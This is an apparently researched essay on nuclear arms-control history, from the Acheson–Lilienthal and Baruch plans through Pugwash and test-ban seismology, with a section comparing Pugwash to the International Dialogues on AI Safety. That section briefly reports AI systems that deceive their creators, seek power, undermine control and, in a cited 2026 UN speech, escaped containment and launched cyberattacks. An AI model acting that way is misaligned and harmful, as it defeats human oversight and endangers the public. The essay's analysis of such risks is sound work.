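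The specially treated fuel was a weak point in the plan. The consultants thought the Authority could *denature* plutonium and enriched uranium by mixing in something that made them unsuitable for bombs but still usable in reactors. They knew that a country could reverse the process with a large effort, and they estimated that diverting the fuel of one power reactor might yield a few weapons after two or three years. Within days of publication, the public was asking how much safety this gave. In a press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the State Department announced that General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had called together scientists to examine the question. Zaidi and Dafoe note that it is not technically possible to make material that is useful in reactors but useless for weapons, so the line between safe and dangerous reactors was less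 secure than the plan required.

### Scientists at the frontier

Barnard and colleagues wanted the international authority to be the best-informed organization in the world on atomic energy, because one that only policed the field would not have known what to look for. It would have its own laboratories in several countries and would even do research on atomic explosives. Someone had to find out whether new kinds of bomb were possible, and the consultants thought it safer for an international body to do this than for rival governments to do it in secret.

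Research would also make inspection less hostile. When a university wanted a research reactor, it would send the design to the Authority, which would suggest improvements and lease the fuel. The Authority's scientists would later visit as advisers and colleagues, and while helping they would see what was going on and learn who was working on what. This was probably the most original part of the plan, because it used the exchange of knowledge as a means of verification.

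The plan required the United States to give up its secrets, but in stages. Delegates negotiating the treaty would receive theory and general description, much of it already public. The Authority would receive most of the remaining science when it was established, manufacturing methods as it took over each industry, and the design of the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first release could save as much as a year for an advanced country that could otherwise build a bomb in five.

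The consultants accepted that drawback because the other delegates had to know enough to recognize that the Americans were not withholding anything relevant. They also warned that too much caution about later releases might prevent the Authority from coming into existence. However, their plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs on any particular date.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman's government chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. In *The Baruch Plan*, a speech to the UN commission on 14 June, Baruch (1946) kept the international authority and the demand that it lead the world in atomic knowledge. His largest addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance and subject to no country's veto, for offenses such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), this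 automatic punishment went much further than the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block sanctions. Baruch argued that no country should have this power over sanctions involving atomic weapons, because there would be no time to debate. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would wait until the whole system, including the penalties, was working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

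Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the veto was worth fighting over, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be the threat of war, with or without a Security Council vote. They also point out that Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the United States had given up little, and the United States could then have withdrawn. This criticism is fair, but it also applies in part to the earlier report. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had made raw materials the Authority's first job too, for the technical reason that nothing else could be controlled unless raw materials were.

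### The Soviet objections

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty that reversed the order. Countries would first promise not to make, store or use atomic weapons, and would destroy their stocks within three months. Each would then pass its own laws to punish violators. Two UN committees, both under the Security Council and its veto, would organize the exchange of atomic information and monitor compliance. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have disarmed before anyone could check the other countries.

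Gromyko defended this order for years. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he argued that control was meaningless until there was a ban to enforce. He called the proposed authority a kind of international trust that American financial and industrial monopolies would run as they pleased. The suspicion had some basis, since almost all the people who had experience building such plants were American, British or Canadian.

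The Soviet position on inspection shifted during 1946. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that Gromyko told a closed committee in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, describes what followed. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any verification and that this weakened its case. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take routine decisions by majority vote, though he still insisted on the veto over sanctions.

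The commission adopted the American principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) called the veto the only major disagreement. That was too hopeful, because at the same meeting Gromyko had demanded a treaty banning the weapons without delay. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* had reported that three of the ten supporters, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, disliked the Americans' refusal to compromise. After the vote, the plan went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Debate continued into 1948, but OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, describes the plan as dead by early 1947.

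Better wording on the veto would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. On the American side, OSTI cites fear of the Soviet army in Europe while American troops were going home. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and that there were more than enough causes of failure. The consultants believed that shared research could support verification, but no country ever tried it, so the failure of the talks reveals little about whether they were right.

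### The secrecy law

Congress chose secrecy while the diplomats were still arguing. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech. The act put the American program under a civilian commission and created a category called *restricted data*, which covered the making of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material for power. Such information was secret from the moment it existed, even if nobody had classified it. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

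The act also prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. After the UN talks failed, there was no prospect of such safeguards, so secrecy that was meant to be temporary had no obvious end.

Britain had merged its bomb project into the American one during the war, and the act now shut it out. It built a bomb on its own and tested it in October 1952. The Soviet Union had tested one in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officials. The consultants had written in March 1946 that the American lead would change profoundly over the next five to twenty years, and the Soviet test came less than three and a half years later.

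Spies helped the Soviet Union build its bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on details of the American design from Los Alamos in 1945, so the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 came too late to prevent the most damaging leak. The act may still have slowed countries with fewer spies and less industry, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, and it gave Britain another reason to build its own bomb.

### Atoms for Peace and the Geneva conference

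By late 1953 the United States was keeping nuclear knowledge secret that two other countries had largely worked out for themselves. On 8 December President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments with fissile material give some of it to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The proposal became known as Atoms for Peace. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to permit cooperation with other countries, and the United States signed agreements with dozens of them over the following years.

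The scientific side of the policy began in Geneva in August 1955, at the first UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. More than 1,400 delegates from 73 countries brought over a thousand papers. The American delegation exhibited a working research reactor. Soviet scientists described the small nuclear power station they had opened at Obninsk the year before.

Governments had declassified a great deal for the occasion, including measurements of how uranium and plutonium nuclei behave when neutrons hit them. Several countries had made these measurements separately and in secret. Their scientists could now compare the results, which largely agreed. This gave each country an independent check on the others' honesty, with less effort than inspections would have required.

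The papers also described, in general terms, the chemistry of *reprocessing*, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Civilian engineers wanted it to recycle fuel, but it is also a necessary step toward a plutonium bomb. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had reserved it for the international authority. Bomb design and the main methods of enriching uranium stayed secret. Governments returned to Geneva in 1958 for a second conference and for separate talks on how to detect nuclear tests.

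### The bargain behind the IAEA

The agency Eisenhower had proposed became the International Atomic Energy Agency, which some people now propose as a model for governing AI. Its founding conference approved a statute in October 1956 that came into force in July 1957. A country that received material or equipment through the agency promised not to use it for any military purpose and to let inspectors check. The agency could also inspect deals between two countries if they asked. It never became the large bank of nuclear fuel that Eisenhower had described, because suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly.

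This was close to the arrangement of national ownership and international inspectors that Lilienthal's group had called hopeless. It was even weaker in its early years, because a country could keep a reactor outside the system if it built the reactor itself or bought it from a supplier that did not insist on inspection. This gap remained until the NPT closed it for the non-nuclear countries that joined the treaty.

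Later events support both sides of the 1946 argument. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret program before 1991, much as the consultants would have predicted. But the great majority of countries with nuclear reactors have never built a bomb. The consultants expected rivalry to wreck any system that left dangerous plants under national control, and they seem to have underestimated how many governments would decide they did not want the weapon.

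### India's route to the 1974 test

India is the clearest case of civilian help contributing to a bomb. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led its nuclear program, presided over the 1955 Geneva conference. The next year Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water for it. The reactor, CIRUS, started up in 1960 at Trombay, near Bombay. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier insisted on international inspection.

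A research reactor of that size unavoidably produces plutonium in its fuel. By the mid-1960s India had a reprocessing plant at Trombay to extract the plutonium, using the same general type of chemistry that delegates had discussed at Geneva. Indian scientists had also trained at American laboratories, where they could pick up tacit knowledge.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS. Its government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied having broken its promise. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had foreseen that a rule based on purpose would leave room for this kind of dispute. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries began to coordinate their restrictions on sales.

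India had its own motive for building a bomb, having lost a border war to China in 1962 and seen China test a bomb in October 1964. Its excellent physicists might have built a suitable reactor without Canada, though probably later and at greater cost. Of the foreign help India received, the Geneva papers seem to have mattered least. Scientists from 73 countries had access to them, and very few of those countries went on to build a bomb, whereas the reactor and the training went to India in particular.

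### What the statistical studies found

Political scientists have compared many countries to see whether civilian nuclear help usually spreads weapons, since one country's history cannot show this. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He tested whether countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons program or acquire a bomb, after allowing for other influences such as security threats. They were, and the link was strongest for countries that also faced a threat. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help lowers the cost of a bomb, which makes building one more tempting to a government that later feels endangered.

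In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own assistance to countries. They separated projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, such as work on uranium or reactor fuel, from those in areas like medicine and agriculture. Countries that received fuel-cycle assistance were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This casts some doubt on the IAEA's founding idea that help would make restraint more attractive.

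Nicholas Miller disputed the wider link in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He compared countries with and without nuclear power programs and did not find that those with programs were significantly more likely to seek or obtain nuclear weapons. Miller agrees that a power program adds technical ability, but argues that it also draws foreign attention that makes a parallel weapons program easier to discover, and leaves the country dependent on suppliers who can cut it off.

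The studies measure different things, so their findings conflict less than they appear to. A cooperation agreement may cover training or a research reactor like CIRUS, which a country can run without much outside help. A commercial power program costs far more and often needs imported fuel, so the government has more to lose if it is caught seeking nuclear weapons.

The harder problem is *selection*. The countries that received help were not a random sample. Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 secretly want a bomb. All 10 ask for civilian help as a first step, and 5 eventually start a weapons program, as they would have done without help. Of the other 90, 40 accept help for ordinary reasons and none starts a program. A researcher would find weapons programs in 10 percent of the 50 countries that received help and in none of the 50 that did not, even though the help had no effect.

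Selection can also make help look less dangerous than it is. If suppliers turn away the governments they distrust most, the countries that receive help will be unusually safe. Researchers can allow for wealth, alliances and known rivalries, but no dataset includes a leader's private intention to build a bomb. Weapons programs are also so rare, and their starting dates so disputed, that reclassifying a few countries can change a result.

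The studies by Fuhrmann and by Brown and Kaplow both concern help given to particular countries. The effect of openness is even harder to measure. The Geneva papers were available to everyone at once, so there is no group of countries without them to compare against.

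## Unofficial meetings of scientists, from Pugwash to the AI dialogues

The scientists who met in Geneva in August 1955 belonged to government delegations, and the conference did not discuss weapons. In unofficial, or Track 2, talks, scientists could discuss weapons without committing their governments. If an idea held up in discussion, they took it home to officials they knew, who might adopt it without mentioning its source.

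### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the first Pugwash conference

On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned BBC listeners about the hydrogen bomb in a broadcast called "Man's Peril". According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought the first step toward averting nuclear war was an authoritative statement of scientific opinion about it. He published one in July 1955 with ten other signatories, including Albert Einstein, who had signed it shortly before his death in April.

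*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Pugwash, 1955) called on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. The signatories wrote that a bomb could now be 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and that its fallout could kill people far from the explosion. In their experience, an expert's view of the danger depended on the expert's knowledge, not politics. They doubted that a ban on hydrogen bombs would survive a war, but thought it would reduce the fear of surprise attack if each side believed the other had disarmed.

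Even this private text needed footnotes to record diplomatic reservations. The American geneticist Hermann Muller accepted a phrase about reducing armaments only if it meant a balanced reduction of all armaments. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist, wanted any limits on national sovereignty to be agreed by all and in the interests of all.

Russell and his colleagues planned to hold the conference in India, but the Suez Crisis prevented it. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, then offered to pay for a meeting in Pugwash, his home village in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists attended in July 1957, including four from the Soviet Union. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs took their name from the village and became a regular event.

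Leo Szilard, a physicist from the wartime bomb project who had been proposing such a meeting since 1945, attended the first Pugwash conference in 1957. In his notes from that August, which The Scientist later published as *Leo Szilard: The First Pugwash*, he wrote that he had feared the meeting would be useless. If the Soviet scientists repeated their government's public positions, the Americans would have almost no choice but to repeat Washington's. He learned most from informal conversations, in which people could answer with a frown or a smile without saying anything.

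Eaton's money soon became a problem. In September 1960 he told a news agency that the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. He was already known for his friendly remarks about the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The historian Carola Sachse found that the strongest reaction came from the three American members of the conferences' organizing committee, not from officials in Washington. The Americans needed their government to take them seriously, which was harder if their patron seemed to speak for the Soviet Union.

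### Sealed seismic stations

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. They disagreed mainly over underground explosions, which can look like earthquakes on distant instruments. The Western governments insisted on inspections. The Soviet Union held that equipment outside a country's borders was enough (ADST, 2016).

The two sides spent years haggling over the number of inspections. A chronology in Time records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections, where the United States had suggested 20. In November 1961 it withdrew that offer, saying the West only wanted to send in spies.

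American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962 proposed a way to reduce the need for inspections. Each country would allow unmanned seismic stations on its territory, in sealed containers that soon became known as black boxes. The instruments would record tremors, and an international body would periodically collect and analyze the records. The proposal addressed the Soviet objection about spies, because no foreigners would live on Soviet soil, and the American worry about cheating, because a broken seal would show that the host had interfered with a station.

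Three months later Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy and offered three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that a settlement seemed possible in early 1963, after the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections, but neither side moved further.

A private conversation had made the deadlock worse. In his letter, Khrushchev claimed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied it. Khrushchev thought he had met an American condition, and then found that the Americans wanted more inspections. Dean and the diplomat were both officials, but scientists' meetings carry the same risk that one person's opinion will be reported to the other government as a promise.

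In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a treaty that banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the three governments signed it in August. Sealed stations were unnecessary because the treaty did not cover underground tests, so the agreement left out the scientists' idea, which had become an official Soviet offer within three months.

### Limits on missile defense

The argument against missile defense took longer to spread, partly because it runs against common sense. Shooting down incoming missiles seems harmless.

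Suppose two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and one of them builds a defense that can stop 300. If the other attacks first with all 1,000, 700 get through, so the defense offers little protection. But if the owner of the defense attacks first and destroys 800 of its rival's missiles, it can stop all the remaining 200. The defense is therefore most useful if its owner starts the war. The rival can see this, so it builds more missiles, and in a crisis it may be tempted to fire before it loses them.

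Two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, presented the case against missile defense at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. Soviet participants were unconvinced. The Soviet Union was building a defense around Moscow, and in June 1967 its premier, Alexei Kosygin, still told President Johnson that defensive weapons were not the problem. A smaller group of American and Soviet scientists, which had grown out of Pugwash, kept debating missile defense between conferences. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each site.

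In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the strongest case that the scientists influenced policy. He used Soviet archives and interviews to trace arguments from international meetings into the Soviet leadership. In his account, the centralized Soviet system made it hard for outsiders to reach decision-makers, but an idea that did reach them could quickly become policy. Senior members of the Academy of Sciences had access to these decision-makers. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse note in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (2018) that he credits Pugwash with a role in preparing both the ABM Treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

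Several other explanations for the ABM Treaty are at least as plausible. Missile defense was expensive and worked badly, and missiles with several warheads were about to make it harder. Soviet leaders may simply have feared that the Americans would build a better system. American officials also made the same argument directly, as Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did to Kosygin in 1967. That July, Andrei Sakharov, a Soviet weapons physicist outside the Pugwash group, urged the party leadership to accept an American proposal for a mutual halt, which suggests that Soviet scientists could reach this conclusion without attending Pugwash meetings.

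### Influence or coincidence

Some admirers credit Pugwash with much more. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, calls it influential in achieving the test ban, the NPT, the ABM Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He co-founded the institute that hosted one of the AI meetings modeled on such precedents, so he has a reason to favor the format. The scientists' best-known proposal on the test ban concerned underground tests, the one kind the treaty did not cover.

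Pugwash and its long-serving secretary general, Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The committee honored their "efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics", which leaves open how much those efforts achieved.

Historians who stress state control point out that the Soviet authorities approved the members of their delegation and expected them to defend official policy and report back. Kraft and colleagues describe critics who regarded Western arms-control campaigners as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Kraft and colleagues agree that Eastern bloc governments tried to influence Western debates about peace, but find it far from clear that this changed policy.

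Supervision probably both hurt and helped the exchanges. A delegate with instructions was less free to think aloud, which was Szilard's worry. But officials might read a report from a scientist whom the party trusted enough to send abroad. A completely independent Soviet physicist, if allowed to travel, would have had better conversations but no officials to report them to.

Kraft and colleagues borrow a distinction between direct influence on policy and indirect influence on the climate of opinion around it. They think Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence too. Many of the relevant government papers are still classified.

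Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If an idea was already in a government's files before the meeting, the meeting cannot have been its source, though it may have helped spread it. An American advisory panel had discussed unmanned seismic stations in 1959, which slightly weakens the claim that the idea of sealed stations came from a meeting. A document showing how the idea reached the government would be stronger evidence, such as a participant's report with an official's approving note in the margin. So would an unusual detail that appears in both the scientists' proposal and the government's. Three sealed boxes are more distinctive than a general preference for less missile defense.

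Historians would also have to count the proposals that failed. Suppose scientists make 50 proposals, and governments would have adopted five of them anyway. Someone who looks only at those five will credit the scientists with influence they didn't have. Accounts by former participants are especially prone to this error, since people remember the proposals that became policy.

By these standards, the case that Pugwash had a direct influence is stronger for the sealed stations than for the ABM Treaty, because the route was shorter, the details were more specific and there were fewer rival explanations. However, the sealed stations changed less than the treaty did.

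### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest present-day counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Four computer scientists convened the first one in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The nonprofit Safe AI Forum organizes the series. The organizers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, states that the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

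| Meeting | Main subject | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Risks from advanced AI | Coordinated research and regulation |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic risks | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice, September 2024 | How to enforce the red lines | Emergency preparedness, safety assurance, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Red lines that outsiders can verify, systems that are safe by design |
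| London, April 2026 | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Testing before release, access controls, shared warnings |

The Beijing signatories wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Such a ban is hard to apply because there is no agreed test for whether a model seeks power.

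Participants at the Venice meeting addressed part of this problem by proposing *early-warning thresholds*, levels of ability somewhat short of a red line. If the red line were a model that could attack a power grid unaided, for example, the threshold might be a model that completes several stages of such an attack in a test. Developers would need to do only limited testing on models below the threshold, but for models above it they would have to submit a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is very unlikely to cause harm. Engineers already write safety cases for other dangerous technologies. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training or release continued.

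The Venice emergency plan called for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. The body would ensure that countries registered advanced models, reported incidents and agreed in advance how to respond if a model crossed a red line. Countries might enforce the rules by closing their markets to those that broke them. The plan also called for independent funds for safety and verification research, eventually equal to a third of all spending on AI research and development. Neither Washington nor Beijing had asked for anything like this, which suggests that the participants were not just repeating official positions.

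The London statement is narrower and more practical. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints it in both languages. The signatories predicted that groups and individuals with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely. They asked for legally binding ability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. They also wrote that leading models already outperform PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to pathogen design, and that AI may soon let far more people attempt mass-casualty attacks. They claimed less about laboratory work, saying only that the models of mid-2025 could help non-experts with some steps, which fits the results of the trial with novices.

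Terrorists and criminals are an easier subject for a joint text than red lines, because both governments already regard them as enemies. Even so, the English and Chinese versions differ in a way that hardly matters in an appeal but would in a treaty. The English version gives the stakes as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

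### What governments have taken up

No government has publicly adopted an IDAIS proposal and named the dialogues as its source. The boldest claim of influence comes from Zhang, one of the conveners. He said in a press release on the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a critical reference in drawing up policies and regulations. He did not name any cases, though he may well know of some that are not public.

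Chinese officials use similar language. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that in September 2026 China released the third version of its AI safety framework, and its foreign ministry called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". The timing is evidence against crediting IDAIS for this language, because China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for AI to remain under human control on 18 October 2023, about two weeks before the first dialogue.

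*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese policymakers worry mainly about political and social harm, such as deepfakes of leaders or chatbots that make users dependent. It sees limited signs that Beijing is beginning to take large-scale dangers more seriously, with cyberattacks among the first. The London meeting therefore chose a subject that Chinese officials were already inclined to listen to. That makes agreement more likely, but it also makes it harder to show that the scientists caused any policy that follows.

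Other unofficial channels overlap with this one. One of them, a dialogue on AI and international security, held its 13th round in Dubai in November 2025 (CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, 2025). More than 30 people took part, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. They worked on a scheme for ranking AI risks and on what each side means by "loss of control". If the official US–China talks on AI adopt a shared definition of that term, both groups will be able to claim some credit for it.

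### Access to officials

Pugwash could reach the top of both the American and Soviet governments. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow attended the Moscow conference in late 1960, weeks before they joined Kennedy's White House staff. During the 1960s, heads of state sent messages of support to the conferences' opening ceremonies. The Soviet participants came from an academy that advised the leadership on weapons.

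IDAIS seems to have better access in China than in the United States. After the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, and the organizers report that the officials in Beijing responded enthusiastically. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, is a regular participant. The published lists of signatories for the first three meetings include people from Singapore's government and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but no serving American official.

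The conveners have a public platform that the early Pugwash scientists lacked. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks. The Shanghai signatories had warned 14 months earlier that some systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them. In October, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among about 400 scientists who asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports. The request resembles the Venice proposal of two years earlier, which suggests that the idea has spread among scientists and that governments have not acted on it.

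Every IDAIS meeting so far has produced a public statement. Participants who must agree on a text in a few days have less time for the exploratory talk that Szilard valued, and they may be less willing to think aloud when their names will be published.

### The companies

Companies such as General Electric and Monsanto helped build American nuclear weapons under government contract, but they could not decide to sell them. A physicist who wanted to change nuclear policy had to persuade a government. AI companies own their models and largely decide when to release them, so scientists who want to slow a release can try to persuade the companies as well as governments.

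IDAIS has included people from AI companies. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed the Beijing statement, and a researcher at Anthropic and Zhipu's chief scientist signed the Venice one. These people know how advanced models behave, and their employers could adopt a safety practice without waiting for a treaty. Gardels puts his hopes in "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside, but these signatories have a commercial interest in it.

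Talks between governments can leave out companies. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* saw the lack of private-sector involvement as a weakness of the official US–China dialogue. Six American companies promised safety controls and regular meetings on common standards in the White House accord of September 2026, but Chinese companies did not take part.

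Company scientists also face a legal risk that Pugwash participants did not. If competitors agree to slow down, a court may treat the agreement as a conspiracy against their customers. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes a lawsuit that already accuses four American developers of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and the pace of improvement. The newsletter suggests that the accord's promise of regular meetings might work as an antitrust waiver. But the accord is a voluntary document between American companies and their government, so Chinese and American engineers who discussed a joint delay at an unofficial meeting could not count on it for protection.

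## How seismologists made a nuclear test ban verifiable

The scientists who proposed sealed seismic stations at Pugwash in 1962 did not know how small an explosion the instruments could detect. Nobody else knew either, which is a large part of why the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. Seismologists spent the next three decades finding out. During that time they also had to deal with an accusation of Soviet cheating that depended on the temperature of the rock under Nevada.

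### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Underground explosions and earthquakes both send out several kinds of wave. The fastest is the *P-wave*, which travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. *Surface waves* are slower and spread along the ground. If enough stations record when the P-wave arrives, a seismologist can estimate the location and depth of its source.

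Seismologists can identify most earthquakes by location alone. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, cite a finding that 90 percent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more can be recognized as earthquakes because they are either at least 30 kilometers down, too deep for anyone to bury a bomb, or at least 25 kilometers out to sea.

For the rest, seismologists compare the P-waves with the surface waves. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces surface waves much more effectively. In data from Nevada, an earthquake's surface waves were on average more than six times as large as those of an explosion with an equally strong P-wave.

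Seismologists established this from about 1963, too late for the first negotiations. In 1958 the only method they agreed on for telling explosions from earthquakes was *first motion*. An explosion should first push the ground up at every distant station, while an earthquake should first pull it down at some of them. In practice the P-wave often grows gradually out of the background noise, so nobody can tell which way the ground moved first. A host country could also cheat by switching a few wires in a station to make upward movement look like downward movement.

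### The 1958 Conference of Experts

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a ban. Khrushchev objected that experts could not settle a political question, but he gave way. Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, the dates given in Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. They had data from a single underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American test Rainier. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

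The number of stations depended on the smallest explosion they had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650, which the Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, called unacceptable. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 stations on land, plus ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. That left between 20 and 100 suspicious events a year, depending on whether one used the Soviet or the American estimate.

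Both sides recommended a system based on Penney's, but they did not agree on what should happen after a suspicious event. The Western experts wanted an inspection every time, and the Soviet experts wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

Within months, new data undermined the design. The United States held another series of underground tests, Hardtack II, that October, and American seismologists concluded from the results that they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude. If an explosion of a given size makes weaker waves than expected, more earthquakes resemble it, because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The seismologists also found that the first motion had to be at least three times as strong as the noise, instead of twice. In January 1959 American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that Penney's system would reach its 90 percent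 target only at about 20 kilotons.

### Two readings of the same data

Specialists met again in Geneva in November 1959 to examine the new figures. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* uses the verbatim records to show that the scientists divided entirely by nationality, with no Soviet scientist defending the American seismograph and no American criticizing it.

The most consequential disagreement was over how magnitude (m) depends on the energy, or *yield*, of an explosion (Y, in kilotons). The Americans fitted m = 3.65 + log Y to their data. The Soviet delegation left out readings from distances at which the Earth's structure weakens the signal, recalculated others, and arrived at m = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. A one-kiloton explosion would therefore have a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes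 a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

The Americans had also brought a theory that a big enough underground cavity could muffle a bomb. The surrounding rock would spring back instead of breaking, and the signal might shrink by a factor of up to 300. The network could then miss a bomb 20 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Soviet officials asked why a country that wanted a treaty was working out how to break it. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield more likely. Such a cavity also proved hard to dig. By 1965 the United States had spent more than $3.2 million on one for a 100-ton test and had not begun to build it.

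Barth found no sign that either delegation argued in bad faith. Hans Bethe, one of the two physicists who presented the cavity theory, was a prominent American supporter of a test ban. The data were too limited to rule out either reading, and each government had given its scientists a different task. The Americans were to update the 1958 estimates, while Fedorov aimed to protect those estimates.

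Later research put the magnitude of a well-coupled one-kiloton test in Nevada at 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two answers. The Soviet experts were closer on the practical question of how many earthquakes would be indistinguishable from explosions. An American seismologist, Carl Romney, had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the figure was about zero. But the Soviet delegation had not shown this in 1959, and much of the improvement came from using surface waves, which neither side had seriously considered.

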